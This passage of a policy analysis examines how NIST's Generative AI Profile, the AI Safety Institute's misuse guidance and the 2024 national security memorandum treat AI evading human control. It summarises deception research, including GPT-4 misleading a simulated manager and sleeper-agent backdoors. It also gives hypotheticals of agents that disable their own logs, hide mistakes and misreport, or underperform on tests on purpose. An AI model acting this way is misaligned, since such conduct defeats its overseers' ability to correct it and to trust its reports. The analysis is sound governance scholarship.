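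There is an innocent explanation, since the footnote only shows what kind of model the Profile covers. Two of the three dangers also have their own entries later in the Profile, but the evasion of human control does not. CBRN weapons are the first of the twelve risks, and the entry on information security includes "automated discovery and exploitation of vulnerabilities", which is close to the order's wording on cyberattacks.

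In the fifth footnote, NIST suggests grouping the risks into malfunction, misuse and systemic risks. It derived this grouping partly from the *International scientific report on the safety of advanced AI* (2024), which Britain's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology had published ten weeks earlier. Seventy-five experts contributed to that interim report, including a US Commerce Department official on its advisory panel. The report's section on malfunctions covers three subjects: products that users misunderstand, bias, and loss of control. NIST kept bias in its malfunction category but replaced the other two with confabulation, harmful content, privacy and poorly vetted components.

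The experts who wrote for DSIT were no more alarmed about the systems of the day than NIST was. They reported broad agreement that known general-purpose systems posed no significant risk of loss of control, because their capabilities were too limited. They still gave the subject a section of its own, and set out evidence on both sides:

- Models can achieve an objective in a way nobody intended. Some chatbots, for example, adjusted their stated views to match the user's, whatever the truth, and got better feedback as a result.
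- In mathematical models of idealised agents, many agents gather resources, interfere with oversight and avoid being switched off, because these things help with almost any goal. Most of this work assumes that the agent's goal is chosen at random, however, and real developers have a good deal of influence over what they train a model to do.
- Some of the more capable recent models had been easier to control than their predecessors, thanks to better training and oversight tools.
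- Even an irreversible loss of control need not be a catastrophe. Computer viruses have spread almost irreversibly for decades without bringing down the internet.

They also reported that experts disagreed about the likelihood of losing control of future systems and had no agreed method for settling the question. Experts still disagreed in 2026. NIST had the source at hand and could have summarised all this in a paragraph.

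The third detail is the category "Human-AI Configuration", which covers people who trust a system too much, needlessly distrust a useful one, or become emotionally attached to a chatbot. NIST grouped the category under misuse, although becoming attached to a chatbot isn't misusing it. All of these problems start with the person. None involves a system that works around the people supervising it, though the category's name might suggest that it covers who is in charge of whom.

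Over-reliance has some connection with loss of control. DSIT's experts said that people who rely too heavily on AI agents will find it harder to oversee them, and some definitions of loss of control include control that people gradually give away. But Autio and colleagues discussed over-reliance mainly as a reason people might believe false or biased output. They came closer to the subject of deception when they discussed confabulation, noting that a language model could falsely claim to be human. They described how far models can deceive people as an emerging area of study.

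### Suggested actions that come near the subject

A company that followed the Profile would have some protection against a model that got out of control, because the measures it recommends apply whatever the cause of the failure. NIST suggested having a plan to halt the development or deployment of a system that poses unacceptable risk, making sure people can deactivate a system when necessary, and deciding in advance what would justify doing so. It also recommended exercises to find "anomalous or unforeseen failure modes".

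NIST did not suggest checking whether a model would interfere with its own deactivation or behave differently when it detects a test. Several of its suggested actions come close but serve another purpose. One is to observe how a system interacts with external networks. An operator would want this information about an agent that might copy itself elsewhere, but NIST's particular concern was content provenance, meaning records of where a piece of digital content came from and how people have altered it. Another is to record when human operators override a system's decisions, and NIST also gave provenance as the reason for this. The term "autonomous agents" appears once, in a long list of security threats that includes reverse engineering and model theft.

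One action in the Profile, read literally, is about a model acting by itself. Under it, companies should plan, before developing highly capable models, to evaluate "whether the model may misuse CBRN information or capabilities" or offensive cyber capabilities. This is probably loose drafting, because elsewhere in the Profile it is people who misuse them.

NIST also asked for evidence in its advice on whistleblowers. It suggested protecting employees who report that their organisation poses a "specific and empirically well-substantiated negative risk to public safety". An engineer who suspected that a model was hiding something from its testers, but couldn't yet prove it, might not be protected.

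### Whether CBRN weapons pass the filter

CBRN weapons are the best test of the filter, because NIST put them first on the list even though it reported that the evidence for the risk was weak. Its section on them begins "In the future", then describes recent research, including work by OpenAI and the research organisation RAND, in which language models gave "minimal assistance beyond traditional search engine queries" to someone planning a biological attack. NIST concluded that the best models in those studies did not substantially increase the likelihood of such an attack. It noted that making a weapon would still take expertise, materials and infrastructure, and that some of the capabilities it had described were beyond existing tools.

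DSIT's experts had reached much the same view. They found no strong evidence that current general-purpose systems posed a risk of biological weapons.

Whether CBRN weapons belong under NIST's rule against speculative risks depends on what "an existing empirical evidence base" means. They don't qualify if it means evidence that AI is already causing the harm or could do so now, but they do if it means that researchers have investigated the question with experiments, whatever they found. NIST seems to have used the second meaning when it included them. It also allowed for future risks elsewhere, mentioning disinformation threats from future models trained on new kinds of data.

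A background paper for a committee of the California State Assembly describes the risks of frontier models in general as "speculative and remote", although the consequences could be catastrophic. The paper mentions both models that behave deceptively and models that help people create biological and chemical weapons. If NIST had applied "speculative" this broadly, it would have excluded the first of its twelve risks along with loss of control.

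### Evidence of deception by mid-2024

Several experiments on deception existed when NIST published its document, and the document cites some of them.

One is *Large language models can strategically deceive their users when put under pressure*, a 2023 technical report by Jérémy Scheurer and colleagues. They had GPT-4 act as a trader at a simulated investment firm, pressured it to make money, and gave it an illegal insider tip. In many runs the model traded on the tip and then, without having been told to deceive anyone, gave its manager a false account of why.

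Another is a 2024 survey of AI deception by Peter Park and colleagues. Their cases include Cicero, Meta's system for playing the board game Diplomacy, which made promises to human players and then broke them. DSIT's experts also described case studies in which AI systems learned, unprompted, to create false beliefs in others because this helped them reach a goal.

Murray and colleagues pointed NIST to a different kind of experiment, in which Evan Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic and elsewhere deliberately trained models to behave well until a particular trigger appeared, and then to misbehave. Standard safety training failed to remove the hidden behaviour. This was evidence that developers might be unable to remove deception once it was there, but because the researchers had put it there, it did not show that deception would arise by itself.

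NIST's references also include *Model evaluation for extreme risks*, a 2023 paper by Toby Shevlane and colleagues, who proposed testing models both for dangerous capabilities and for the tendency to use them. NIST linked to the paper in the section on information security and used it only in discussing cyberattacks.

None of these researchers had seen a model escape human control. The settings were artificial, and a model that lies about a simulated trade is very different from one that people can't shut down. Still, the order's third criterion specifies deception as a means of evading oversight, and GPT-4 had done a small version of that when it misled its simulated manager. If NIST's test was whether an empirical evidence base existed, deception met it, because several experiments on deception had produced positive results by then, while those on biological weapons had mostly produced negative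 ones.

One difference between the two risks does support NIST's position. With weapons, the user supplies the intent, so only the model's capability was in doubt. Loss of control also depends on the model's propensity, which was in doubt too, and there was very little evidence on how the components of the risk might combine.

### The case for NIST's choice

NIST kept the Profile narrow partly because it had drawn on a public working group that discussed only four topics: governance, content provenance, testing before deployment, and incident disclosure. Autio and colleagues wrote that the suggested actions therefore mainly address those topics. This is why many of the actions concern watermarks and the history of digital images, and few concern agents.

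This is only a partial defence, because the four topics shaped the actions more than the list of risks, and environmental impacts made the list although they fit none of the four especially well. Testing before deployment would also have been an obvious place for advice on deception. The Profile warned there that existing tests might be inadequate or might not match real conditions, and a model that behaves differently under test would be a clear example.

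A better argument for setting the risk aside is that most of the Profile's readers buy generative AI rather than develop it. A hospital choosing software to summarise patient records can guard against confabulated diagnoses, but it has no control over whether frontier models learn to evade oversight. Advice on loss of control would have been useful to perhaps a dozen companies. The same is true of some of the Profile's advice on CBRN weapons, but the order had repeatedly directed agencies to address those.

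NIST is also a measurement agency, and in July 2024 it could offer little guidance on measuring this risk. DSIT's experts had found no agreed way to assess how likely a loss of control was. If NIST had told companies to test for it, most would have had to guess how, and some might have treated passing a poor test as proof of safety. That would have been a serious problem because others build NIST's guidance into contracts and rules.

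These arguments are good reasons for not recommending specific tests, but weaker reasons for not mentioning the risk at all. NTIA described it in a footnote and explained why it was not yet pressing, and DSIT's experts gave it a few pages. NIST itself advised companies to track risks they cannot measure quantitatively and to explain why they can't. By that standard, the Profile should have included a short entry on loss of control, with a note that the evidence was limited.

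NIST's AI Safety Institute published draft guidance on misuse the same month, but it dealt with harm that people cause on purpose, not loss of control.

### The argument over waiting for evidence

NIST's filter reflects the common view that officials have limited attention and money and should spend them on harms they can already observe. *Are AI existential risks real and what should we do about them*, a 2025 commentary from the Washington think tank Brookings, defends this view. Policymakers had recently turned away from existential risks, which the commentary calls "all to the good" for the time being, because they and AI researchers should devote most of their effort to more urgent problems.

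The usual reply is that severity matters as well as likelihood. A one-in-ten-thousand chance of a disaster that kills ten million people has the same expected death toll as the certain loss of a thousand lives. But this calculation depends on an estimate of the probability. Without evidence, an advocate can choose a number large enough to justify almost any precaution, and a sceptic can choose one small enough to justify none. Probably the best argument for a rule that requires evidence is that it protects an agency from that kind of reasoning.

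The rule works less well when the evidence arrives late. If a chatbot gives bad medical advice, people notice, the developer corrects it, and NIST can add a paragraph to its next edition. An agency can wait for evidence of such harms because they are reversible. Loss of control is by definition hard to reverse, and so is the release of model weights, which is why NTIA wanted indicators that would give advance warning. The disagreement is therefore largely about whether small, recoverable failures will come before large ones. If they do, as the agent incidents of 2026 suggest they may, a filter based on evidence can work, provided that someone updates the guidance when the incidents begin.

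Autio and colleagues wrote that later versions of NIST's Profile would be expanded as "empirical evidence indicates additional risks", but they gave no date and did not specify how much evidence would be enough. NIST could have specified this by adopting indicators and thresholds like NTIA's. In 2025 the White House told NIST to revise the framework behind the Profile, but it wanted changes on other subjects.

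## NIST's misuse guidance has no place for a model acting on its own

Unlike the Generative AI Profile, NIST AI 800-1 is mainly for companies that develop dual-use foundation models. These companies are best placed to find out whether a model evades control, but NIST's AI Safety Institute (AISI), which wrote the guidance, confined it to deliberate misuse.

### Two drafts and no final version

The U.S. AI Safety Institute (AISI) published two drafts of *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models*. The first appeared in July 2024, the same month NIST released the final Profile. The second appeared on 15 January 2025, five days before Trump revoked Executive Order 14110. It was nearly 60 pages long, excluding notes, up from about 20.

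The guidance seems to have remained a draft. NIST announced the second draft in *Updated Guidelines for Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* and invited comments until 15 March 2025. NIST's page *Guidelines* (2024) still had the label "Second Public Draft" in March 2026, but the label is weak evidence because NIST had last edited the page in January 2025. A list of the institute's updates on NIST's website in June 2026 is better evidence. It includes work from well after the comment period, such as an evaluation of models from the Chinese company DeepSeek, and still lists the release of the second draft.

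### How evasion of control became a kind of misuse

Both drafts quote the order's definition of a dual-use foundation model in a footnote to the introduction and again in the glossary. The definition includes three examples of serious risk, the third of which does not appear in the Profile. But the U.S. AI Safety Institute defined misuse risk as the risk that a model "will be deliberately misused to cause harm", and wrote the rest of the guidance about that risk.

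In the introduction to the first draft, AISI wrote that people could misuse a model to develop CBRN weapons, carry out cyberattacks, "aid deception and obfuscation", or generate sexual images of children or of adults who had not consented. The first three items follow the sequence of the order's three examples, so "aid deception and obfuscation" is almost certainly AISI's version of the third example.

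The order describes deception and obfuscation as means of evading human control. AISI kept deception and obfuscation but dropped the evasion of control. The order also left open whether the model or its user does the evading. AISI's use of the verb "aid" settled that it is the user, because a model can only aid somebody else's deception. In its footnote, published within a week, NTIA read the criterion the opposite way, with the model doing the evading.

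AISI made little use of its own reading of the phrase. The first draft's list of known misuse risks for developers to consider includes weapons, cyberattacks and abusive images, but not deception. In the second draft, AISI also removed the phrase from the introduction. It did not explain why, and may just have been tidying up, since nothing else in the first draft depended on the phrase.

The second draft adds two appendices, one on chemical and biological misuse and the other on cyber misuse, which together take up almost half of its pages. NIST described these areas as "high-priority public safety and national security domains". The draft therefore gives detailed advice on the first two of the order's three examples, except for radiological and nuclear weapons, but the third still appears only in the quoted definition.

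Neither draft lists loss of control among the subjects it excludes. The closest exclusion is "risks from accidental AI harms to public safety", which AISI put in an endnote in the first draft and moved to footnote 7, on the page about scope, in the second. A model that deceives its developer fits better under accidents than under misuse because no person intends the harm, though it is not exactly an accident.

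### Seven objectives and the idea of marginal risk

AISI built the guidance around seven objectives for a developer. In the second draft they are:

1. Identify how people might misuse the model, before developing it.
2. Plan how to manage those risks.
3. Protect the model from unauthorised access, if necessary.
4. Measure the risk of misuse.
5. Put safeguards in place before releasing the model.
6. Monitor the model after release and respond to misuse.
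7. Disclose how the company manages the risk.

For each objective, AISI suggested practices, recommended ways to carry them out, and listed documents that would show what the developer had done. A developer can choose other practices if it can explain why they work just as well.

The guidance covers only marginal risk, meaning the extra risk that a model adds to what malicious people could already do with search engines, other software or existing models. The appendix on cyber misuse gives an example in which a model automates a task that takes up 20% of the time an attacker spends on each operation. Each attack now takes 80% as long, so the attacker can attempt 1/0.8 = 1.25 times as many in the same period. If such attacks previously caused an illustrative $1 billion of harm a year, the harm rises to $1.25 billion, and the model's marginal risk is $250 million. The U.S. AI Safety Institute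 warned that real effects are unlikely to be this simple, because each additional target may be harder to break into than the last, or cheaper attacks may attract more attackers.

For rare disasters, AISI suggested multiplying the impact by the increase in likelihood. If a model raised the yearly chance of an attack that kills a million people from 0.10% to 0.15%, its marginal risk would be 500 expected deaths a year.

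### Filling in a threat profile

Before making any of these calculations, a developer writes threat profiles to work out what to measure. Each profile describes one way somebody could use the model to do harm. In the first draft, a profile pairs a model capability with an actor and a malicious task. Under the second draft's glossary, a profile covers the task, the actor, how the actor could use the model, and how this would cause harm. One capability may need several profiles. For example, a criminal gang and a hostile state would make different use of a model that finds software flaws.

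The table below shows two completed profiles. The first uses an actor, a scenario and a barrier from the second draft's appendix on chemical and biological misuse. The second describes a coding agent that turns off a log of its own actions because the log slows it down, then leaves this out of its report to the developer.

| Field | Biological weapon | Agent that hides its actions |
|---|---|---|
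| Capability | Guiding and troubleshooting laboratory work | Changing system settings and writing misleading reports |
| Actor | A small group with malicious intent but little expertise or money | No entry |
| Malicious task | Acquire and release a known pathogen that spreads between people | Concealing what the agent did, though nobody set it this task |
| How the actor uses the model | Asks it for help with work the group could not do alone | No entry |
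| How harm follows | An epidemic | The developer keeps running a system that it would otherwise have corrected |

A developer can use the first profile at every later stage. It can run what AISI calls an uplift study, in which people about as skilled as the group attempt a harmless version of the laboratory work, some with the model's help and some without. It can give a red team the same time and resources as the group and see whether the team gets past the safeguards. It can also choose safeguards to suit the group, such as refusing certain requests or checking who its users are. AISI thought basic checks of this kind would manage many chemical and biological risks by keeping out unsophisticated actors.

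The second profile has no malicious actor as the U.S. AI Safety Institute (AISI) uses the term. The user wanted working code, the developer is the one being deceived, and AISI treats the model as something an actor uses. AISI says misuse risks arise partly from "malicious actors' motivations, resources, and constraints", and that developers should estimate how many such actors there are. A developer who followed these instructions literally would count none and correctly conclude, by AISI's definition, that there was no misuse risk, even though the agent was concealing what it did.

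AISI's version of the third criterion fits the form of actor, capability and task much better. For example, a company's finance director (the actor) might use a model's skill at writing plausible documents (the capability) to hide losses from auditors (the task). This may be why AISI recast the criterion, since a method that starts with a malicious person can cover deception only as something that person uses a model to do.

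The calculation of marginal risk also gives the wrong result for loss of control. AISI told developers to account for "alternative tools already available to threat actors", including other models. That makes sense for misuse, because an attacker who can get the same help elsewhere gains little from one more model. But if two companies each run an agent that might escape their control, an escape by one is no less harmful because the other exists.

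Two passages in the second draft come closer to covering a model that acts on its own. In the chemical and biological appendix, AISI suggested that developers might also consider "unintentional harm from researchers or organizations lacking sufficient safety expertise or oversight". That extends the method to careless people, but it still covers only harm that people cause. In the appendix on measurement, AISI described tests of a "fully autonomous system", such as a hacking exercise in which a model finds and exploits a flaw without help. But AISI explained that in most misuse a malicious actor uses the system as a tool, instructing it or otherwise helping it. These tests measure how much of an attacker's work the model can take over, and the attacker still chooses the goal.

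AISI could easily have added the model to its list of actors. It already asked developers to consider insider threats, such as an employee who behaves maliciously or helps an outside attacker, and an agent that writes code inside a company has some of the same access as that employee. Estimating the agent's motivation would have been harder. For people, AISI could point to past attacks and to what government agencies know about hostile groups, but no comparable record existed for AI systems in January 2025.

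### What would still help against loss of control

A company that followed AI 800-1 would be somewhat better prepared for a loss of control. The Center for Democracy & Technology (2025), a Washington civil liberties group, pointed out in its comments on the second draft that anticipating and planning for risks, testing before release and monitoring afterwards help with many risks besides misuse.

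Capability forecasts are probably the most useful example. Before training a model, a developer estimates what it will be able to do by comparing it with similar models already in use. If one of those models can recognise when it is being tested, the developer has reason to expect that the new one will too. AISI recommended that developers measure capabilities more often during development if the forecast is uncertain.

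Measurement during development matters more for loss of control than for misuse. Outsiders mostly cannot misuse a model until the company releases it or somebody steals it, whereas an agent could evade oversight inside the company months earlier. AISI recommended testing during training, after training, and once the model is part of a product. Some of the cyber tests it suggested would also give evidence about loss of control, because a model that can move through a simulated network and evade its defences might also be able to get out of a test environment.

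The security measures would also help. The U.S. AI Safety Institute recommended safeguards against anyone moving large amounts of data, such as model weights, out of the company. These would hinder a thief, but also a model that tried to copy itself to an outside server. The institute also suggested logging employees' interactions with the riskiest models in case an employee misused one, and those logs could reveal a model behaving strangely.

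After release, a developer should be ready to withdraw a model or go back to an earlier version, and might hold drills to practise its response. In July 2024, the U.S. AI Safety Institute suggested that a company might "not develop the model at all" if no available safeguard was good enough. By January 2025 it had changed this to "delaying the development of the model".

Some of the testing advice could mislead a developer worried about deception. AISI suggested starting with cheap, automated tests to show that a model lacks a dangerous capability, and paying for better ones only if the results are unclear or worrying. This works if the model performs as well as it can. A model that underperformed on purpose would appear to lack the capability, and the developer would stop testing. AISI did tell testers to get the highest performance they could, for example by training the model further,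 which might expose such a model. But it gave that advice because attackers would make the same effort, and neither draft discusses deliberate underperformance.

The advice on reporting is also narrower than it could be. The first draft's heading for this practice refers to "incidents and hazards", although the details concern misuse. The second draft's heading is "Report misuse incidents". The practice would not have covered the breach of another company's systems by Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 during a test in 2026, because no user had intended it.

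### The argument over scope

AISI only briefly justified the guidance's narrow scope. In the second draft, it wrote that the guidance does not address all important risks from foundation models, and that developers should manage the others too. It referred them to other documents, including the Generative AI Profile, for help with those risks. But NIST had left risks it considered speculative out of the Profile, so neither document gave developers advice on loss of control.

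The Center for Democracy & Technology gave a better defence, arguing that one document cannot practically cover every type of risk. It thanked AISI for making the limits explicit and stressed that developers should still work on the risks the guidance leaves out. The method also supports a narrow scope. Each profile names an actor and a task, so a developer can test its assumptions one by one. A wider document might have been vaguer.

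Biosecurity researchers at the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security objected that Biden's order had not asked for a document about misuse alone. Their comments on the first draft, published as *NIST AI 800-1, Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2024), noted that the order had called for guidelines on the "safety, security, and trustworthiness" of these models. They complained that AISI had "buried" the exclusion of accidents in a note, and asked it either to cover accidental misuse or to put the limit in the title and write a second document. The accidents they had in mind were biological, such as a laboratory making a dangerous virus to check whether a model's design would work. But their point about the order applies equally to loss of control, which the order had named in the definition that AISI quoted.

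Two groups raised the subject of agents. In *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models*, the Centre for the Governance of AI's comments on the first draft, Schuett, Williams and colleagues asked for advice on how monitoring after release should account for agents. The second draft's objective on monitoring still does not mention them. The Institute for Security and Technology (IST), a think tank, then suggested addressing the problem under that objective. IST's *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* described agents that start out doing authorised work but "eventually deviate from their intended scope", and perhaps cooperate with other agents to get around controls. It called this an underdeveloped area of research.

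The Center for AI Policy, an advocacy group, made the most direct request in March 2025. Its *Comment on AISI's Second Draft* (2025) agreed that the draft should focus on misuse, and asked NIST for a companion document on technical risks such as "misalignment, loss of control". A misaligned system pursues goals that its developers did not intend. AISI already had a mandate for more guidance in Biden's national security memorandum of October 2024, which it cited as instructing it to advise developers on testing and managing risks to safety as well as security.

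A companion document would probably have worked better than a wider AI 800-1. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (2024), a Berkeley nonprofit that studies the dangers of advanced AI, had given a reason in its comments on the first draft. It too looked forward to separate guidance on accidents and misalignment. AISI had told developers to set their own thresholds for unacceptable misuse risk, and the institute replied that nobody yet had good methods for telling whether a model had crossed a threshold stated as a probability. Companies might use weak arguments to claim they were within their limits, and the institute particularly did not want those arguments to become standard for misaligned systems, where they would be even less valid.

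## October 2024: the national security memorandum orders tests of autonomy

On 24 October 2024, President Biden issued the *National Security Memorandum on Advancing the United States' Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (NSM-25), which directed NIST's AI Safety Institute (AISI) to lead voluntary tests of frontier models before their release. One subject of the tests was "system autonomy", which is close to one of the speculative risks that NIST had left out of its Generative AI Profile three months earlier.

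Testing takes up a small part of a long document. Shaw (2025), in *The National Security Memo on AI*, counted more than 80 tasks that it requires of agencies, from work on visas for AI specialists to work on weak points in the chip supply chain. Biden's main aims were to keep American developers ahead of foreign rivals and to get the military and intelligence agencies to use their models sooner. His national security adviser, Jake Sullivan, argued that safety work would speed up adoption because agencies are slower to adopt systems they don't trust, according to *The Biden Administration's National Security Memorandum on AI Explained*, a guide from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS).

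### What AISI had to test

In Section 3.3(c), Biden instructed the Commerce Department, acting through AISI, to build a lasting ability to test frontier models for risks relating to cybersecurity, biosecurity, chemical weapons and system autonomy, and for other risks as appropriate. He left nuclear risk to the Department of Energy.

Section 3.3(e)(i) contains the first job with a deadline. Within 180 days, which meant by 22 April 2025, AISI was to seek to test at least two frontier models before their developers released them. The tests had to assess whether a model could:

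- aid offensive cyber operations;
- speed up the development of biological or chemical weapons;
- "autonomously carry out malicious behavior";
- automate the development and deployment of other models with such capabilities;
- give rise to other risks that AISI identified.

AISI then had to tell the developer, the national security adviser and other agencies what it had found, and suggest fixes before release. It also had to send the president a report within 270 days and at least once a year after that. Each report had to cover the findings, whether fixes had been necessary and had worked, and whether the testing methods were good enough. The last requirement was especially relevant to autonomy, because there were no settled methods for measuring it.

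These instructions bound the Commerce Department, but companies could refuse to take part. The deadline was "subject to private sector cooperation", and AISI only had to "pursue" the tests. A developer with a worrying model could have withheld it from testing. However, AISI already had voluntary agreements with some companies, and it published results for one Anthropic model and one OpenAI model before the end of 2024.

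The memorandum still changed what AISI was for. A senior Biden administration official quoted by CSIS called it a "formal charter" for the institute. AISI's May 2024 strategy had set three broad goals: to advance the science of AI safety, spread its practices, and support the institutions working on it. The memorandum's list was much more specific than these goals, none of which named a particular danger. CSET's *The National Security Memorandum on Artificial Intelligence*, a set of reactions from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, describes AISI's work up to then as guidance and best practices. Colin Shea-Blymyer, a research fellow there, counted eight new tasks with deadlines in the following year, for an institute that "lacks significant funding and staff".

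### What "system autonomy" means

The memorandum does not define system autonomy. The best evidence of the term's meaning is two items in section 3.3(e)(i), on autonomous malicious behaviour and automated development of models, which do not clearly fit under any other heading in section 3.3(c).

"Malicious behavior" is ambiguous in much the same way as the third criterion in Executive Order 14110. Suppose a model runs an extortion scheme from start to finish by itself. If a criminal gave it that task, this is misuse. If a charity asked it to raise money and it chose extortion, no user intended the harm, and the charity may have trouble stopping it. "Carry out" fits the first case slightly better, because people usually carry out a plan that somebody has made. But the memorandum lists aid to attackers separately, at least for cyber operations, so this item was presumably meant to cover something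 more.

A tester might use the same exercise for both cases, setting up a simulated company, giving the model a harmful goal and some software tools, and seeing how far it gets without help. Because the tester supplies the goal, the result measures the model's ability to pursue it, not its propensity to do so unprompted.

The item on developing other models covers a risk that the first three items miss. A model might be poor at finding software flaws but good enough at machine learning to train a second model that finds them. It would appear safe on a cyber test and still give its user, or itself, a way to get that capability. A model that can do a developer's research also leaves fewer people closely involved in the work, and they are the people most likely to notice when something has gone wrong.

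### How close autonomy comes to loss of control

Autonomy concerns what a model can do alone, whereas loss of control also depends on whether people can correct it, so a model's autonomy score can be a poor guide to the risk of losing control. An agent that reorganises a supplier database for a week without help, but stops as soon as its operator tells it to, would score very highly on autonomy. A second agent might lose track of its work after ten minutes, but in that time delete the record of a mistake and report that all went well. It would score badly, although it would have done roughly what the third criterion describes, which is evading oversight by deception.

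The second agent is not very dangerous, however, because it can do so little by itself. Bengio and colleagues give capabilities, propensity and opportunity as the three conditions for severe loss of control, and autonomy is a capability. A model that can't pursue a goal for long is unlikely to stay out of human control for long. A low score is therefore fairly good evidence against the severe scenarios, provided the model performed as well as it could, but a high score doesn't settle whether the model would deceive people or has a propensity to escape control.

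This makes autonomy a sensible place to start. NTIA had set loss of control aside that summer partly because agents could not yet do complex tasks independently, and AISI's tests could have shown when they became able to. In CNAS's *Noteworthy* (2024), a line-by-line commentary on the memorandum, the researcher Caleb Withers wrote that frontier models were worse than people at staying "on track" towards a high-level goal over long periods. He thought progress on this could transform autonomous hacking and experiments with weapons materials. His examples concern misuse more than models that resist their operators, which suggests that autonomy is also worth testing because it makes most kinds of misuse easier.

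The last item in the memorandum's testing list let AISI add risks of its own choosing, so it could have tested whether models deceive their testers or interfere with being switched off. But the memorandum didn't require those tests, and AISI was a small institute that already had four compulsory subjects to cover.

### Developers got no guidance on autonomy

Biden gave AISI the same 180 days to issue guidance for developers on how to test for and manage risks. Section 3.3(e)(ii) lists five topics that the guidance had to include. The first is how to measure capabilities relevant to biological and chemical weapons and to automated cyber operations. The second is societal risks, such as people using models to harass or impersonate someone, and the third is how to prevent "malicious or improper use". The other two are general: how to test whether safeguards work, and how to manage risk from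 before development until after release.

The list omits autonomy, although the testing instructions in the same subsection include it. A developer could therefore give AISI a model for autonomy tests without having any federal advice on how to run such tests itself. The developer's own tests matter at least as much as the government's, because an agent could evade oversight inside the company well before release.

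The two appendices that AISI added to its misuse guidance in January 2025 match the first topic. AISI could also have added one on autonomy, since the topics were only a minimum, but it either chose not to or ran out of time.

There is a reasonable case for testing a risk before giving advice on it. AISI could drop a method that worked badly on two models with little harm done, but companies may rely on a method in published guidance for years. AISI's guidelines under Biden's earlier order, which were about misuse, may also have influenced the drafters, who told AISI to build on them.

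NSM-25 takes over the definitions in section 3 of Executive Order 14110, including the one for "dual-use foundation model", whose third criterion concerns evasion of human control. The guidance task uses that term, so such evasion was formally within its scope, though it was not one of the task's topics. The testing tasks instead use the term "frontier AI model", which NSM-25 defines by a system's performance on benchmarks and similar assessments. The third criterion therefore had no bearing on which models AISI tested or what it tested them for.

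### The classified programmes

Biden also ordered classified tests, most of them by agencies with long experience of the threat concerned. He gave the National Security Agency (NSA) 120 days to develop rapid tests of how far AI systems, "if misused", could speed up offensive cyber operations. The Department of Energy had the same time to seek to develop tests for nuclear and radiological risks, mainly through the National Nuclear Security Administration, which maintains the country's nuclear weapons.

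The section's most detailed instructions were for the Department of Energy, which had to build facilities that could run tests with secret data, create and update automated tests, and set up an interface for human red teams. Within 180 days, the department had to be able to finish a first evaluation of a frontier model no more than 30 days after receiving it. The testers were to examine the model largely as its developer had made it and, where appropriate, after further training that might bring out more dangerous abilities. At least once a year, the department had to tell the president whether any of the results called for corrective action.

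Testing for chemical and biological weapons risks was less advanced. The Department of Energy, the Department of Homeland Security and AISI had 210 days to agree on a roadmap for classified tests, and the Department of Energy had 270 days to set up a pilot project that could run them.

The table compares the treatment of each risk in the public text.

| Risk | Who tests without classified data | Named topic in developer guidance | Classified programme |
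|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber operations | AISI | Yes | NSA |
| Biological and chemical weapons | AISI | Yes | Joint roadmap, then a Department of Energy pilot |
| Nuclear and radiological weapons | Department of Energy | No | Department of Energy |
| System autonomy | AISI | No | None |
| Harassment, bias and other societal harms | AISI, as appropriate | Yes | None |

Autonomy is the only risk in the table with neither a guidance topic nor a classified programme. Nuclear weapons also have no guidance topic, but a federal department with its own laboratories is responsible for them.

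Secrecy would probably have helped less with autonomy than with weapons. As Withers explained, governments hold much of the high-quality data that could make a model more dangerous in an adversary's hands, and unclassified tests have obvious limits for risks such as nuclear proliferation. There was no comparable secret knowledge about how AI models get out of control. The people who knew most about that worked at AI companies, universities and nonprofits, and published much of what they found.

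Assigning autonomy tests to AISI alone had a disadvantage, though. If AISI lost staff or changed its priorities, the NSA could continue cyber tests and the Department of Energy could continue nuclear tests, but no other agency was assigned to test autonomy.

NSM-25 also has a classified annex on what the public text calls additional sensitive national security issues. The only example given is countering adversaries' use of AI. That is a concern about people, but one example is weak evidence of what else the annex contains. The annex may include a programme on autonomy, so the "None" in the table applies only to what Biden published.

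### Harm without malicious intent

NSM-25 acknowledges in its opening section that harm could occur "even without malicious intent" if AI systems and processes lack sufficient protections. Paul Scharre of CNAS thought the line was significant because so much of the memorandum is about the danger of falling behind competitors. The memorandum later refers to risks from "deliberate misuse and accidents", and its definition of AI safety includes preventing harm from the "unintended behavior of AI models".

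That definition is broad enough to include loss of control, and much broader than the misuse guidance, from which AISI had excluded accidents three months earlier. If the memorandum was AISI's charter, AISI had permission to work on models that act against everyone's wishes. But the memorandum set few specific tasks based on the broad definition. For example, when an agency found a dangerous model, AISI was to inform the developer if the model's capabilities "could be used to harm public safety significantly", which assumes a user. The task closest to loss of control concerned research. The memorandum asked eight agencies to prioritize research on AI safety and suggested topics such as interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model, which researchers hope will help them detect deception.

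Agencies that wanted to use a model for national security work had to evaluate it themselves, without AISI. Section 4.2(c) lists nine kinds of risk for them to manage, including danger to life and property, privacy, discrimination, poor performance, and operators who don't understand a system's limits. The list doesn't include systems that resist correction, although an agent that ignores its operators could do particular damage on a military network.

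The White House published a separate framework the same day. According to CSIS, it forbids agencies to use AI to remove a human from actions critical to the president's decisions on using nuclear weapons. The rule stops officials from giving control to AI, which some definitions count as a form of loss of control, but it doesn't address an AI system that takes control from them.

### Revoked in June 2026

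Every deadline in the testing section fell after Biden left office. Vivek Chilukuri, also of CNAS, warned at the time that meeting such deadlines would depend on the next administration. In January 2025, Shaw wrote for the Institute for Law & AI that the testing provisions had some chance of lasting because they imposed no duties on private companies. He expected President Trump to cut the passages on bias and discrimination first.

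On his first day, Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 but not the memorandum, NSM-25, according to the list of revocations in the White House's *Executive Order 14148* (2025). He told his national security adviser to review every national security memorandum from Biden's term and recommend within 45 days which ones to rescind. That deadline passed on 6 March 2025, and NSM-25 was still in effect on 2 April, according to the law firm WilmerHale's *Assessing Throughlines in the Trump Administration's AI Regulatory Approach* (2025).

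The instruction for AISI to test for autonomy therefore outlasted the order that had led to it. The third criterion arguably did too, because NSM-25 still referred to the revoked order for its definitions. The practical effect is uncertain because, as Shaw pointed out, a president can informally tell agencies to stop carrying out a memorandum without rescinding it.

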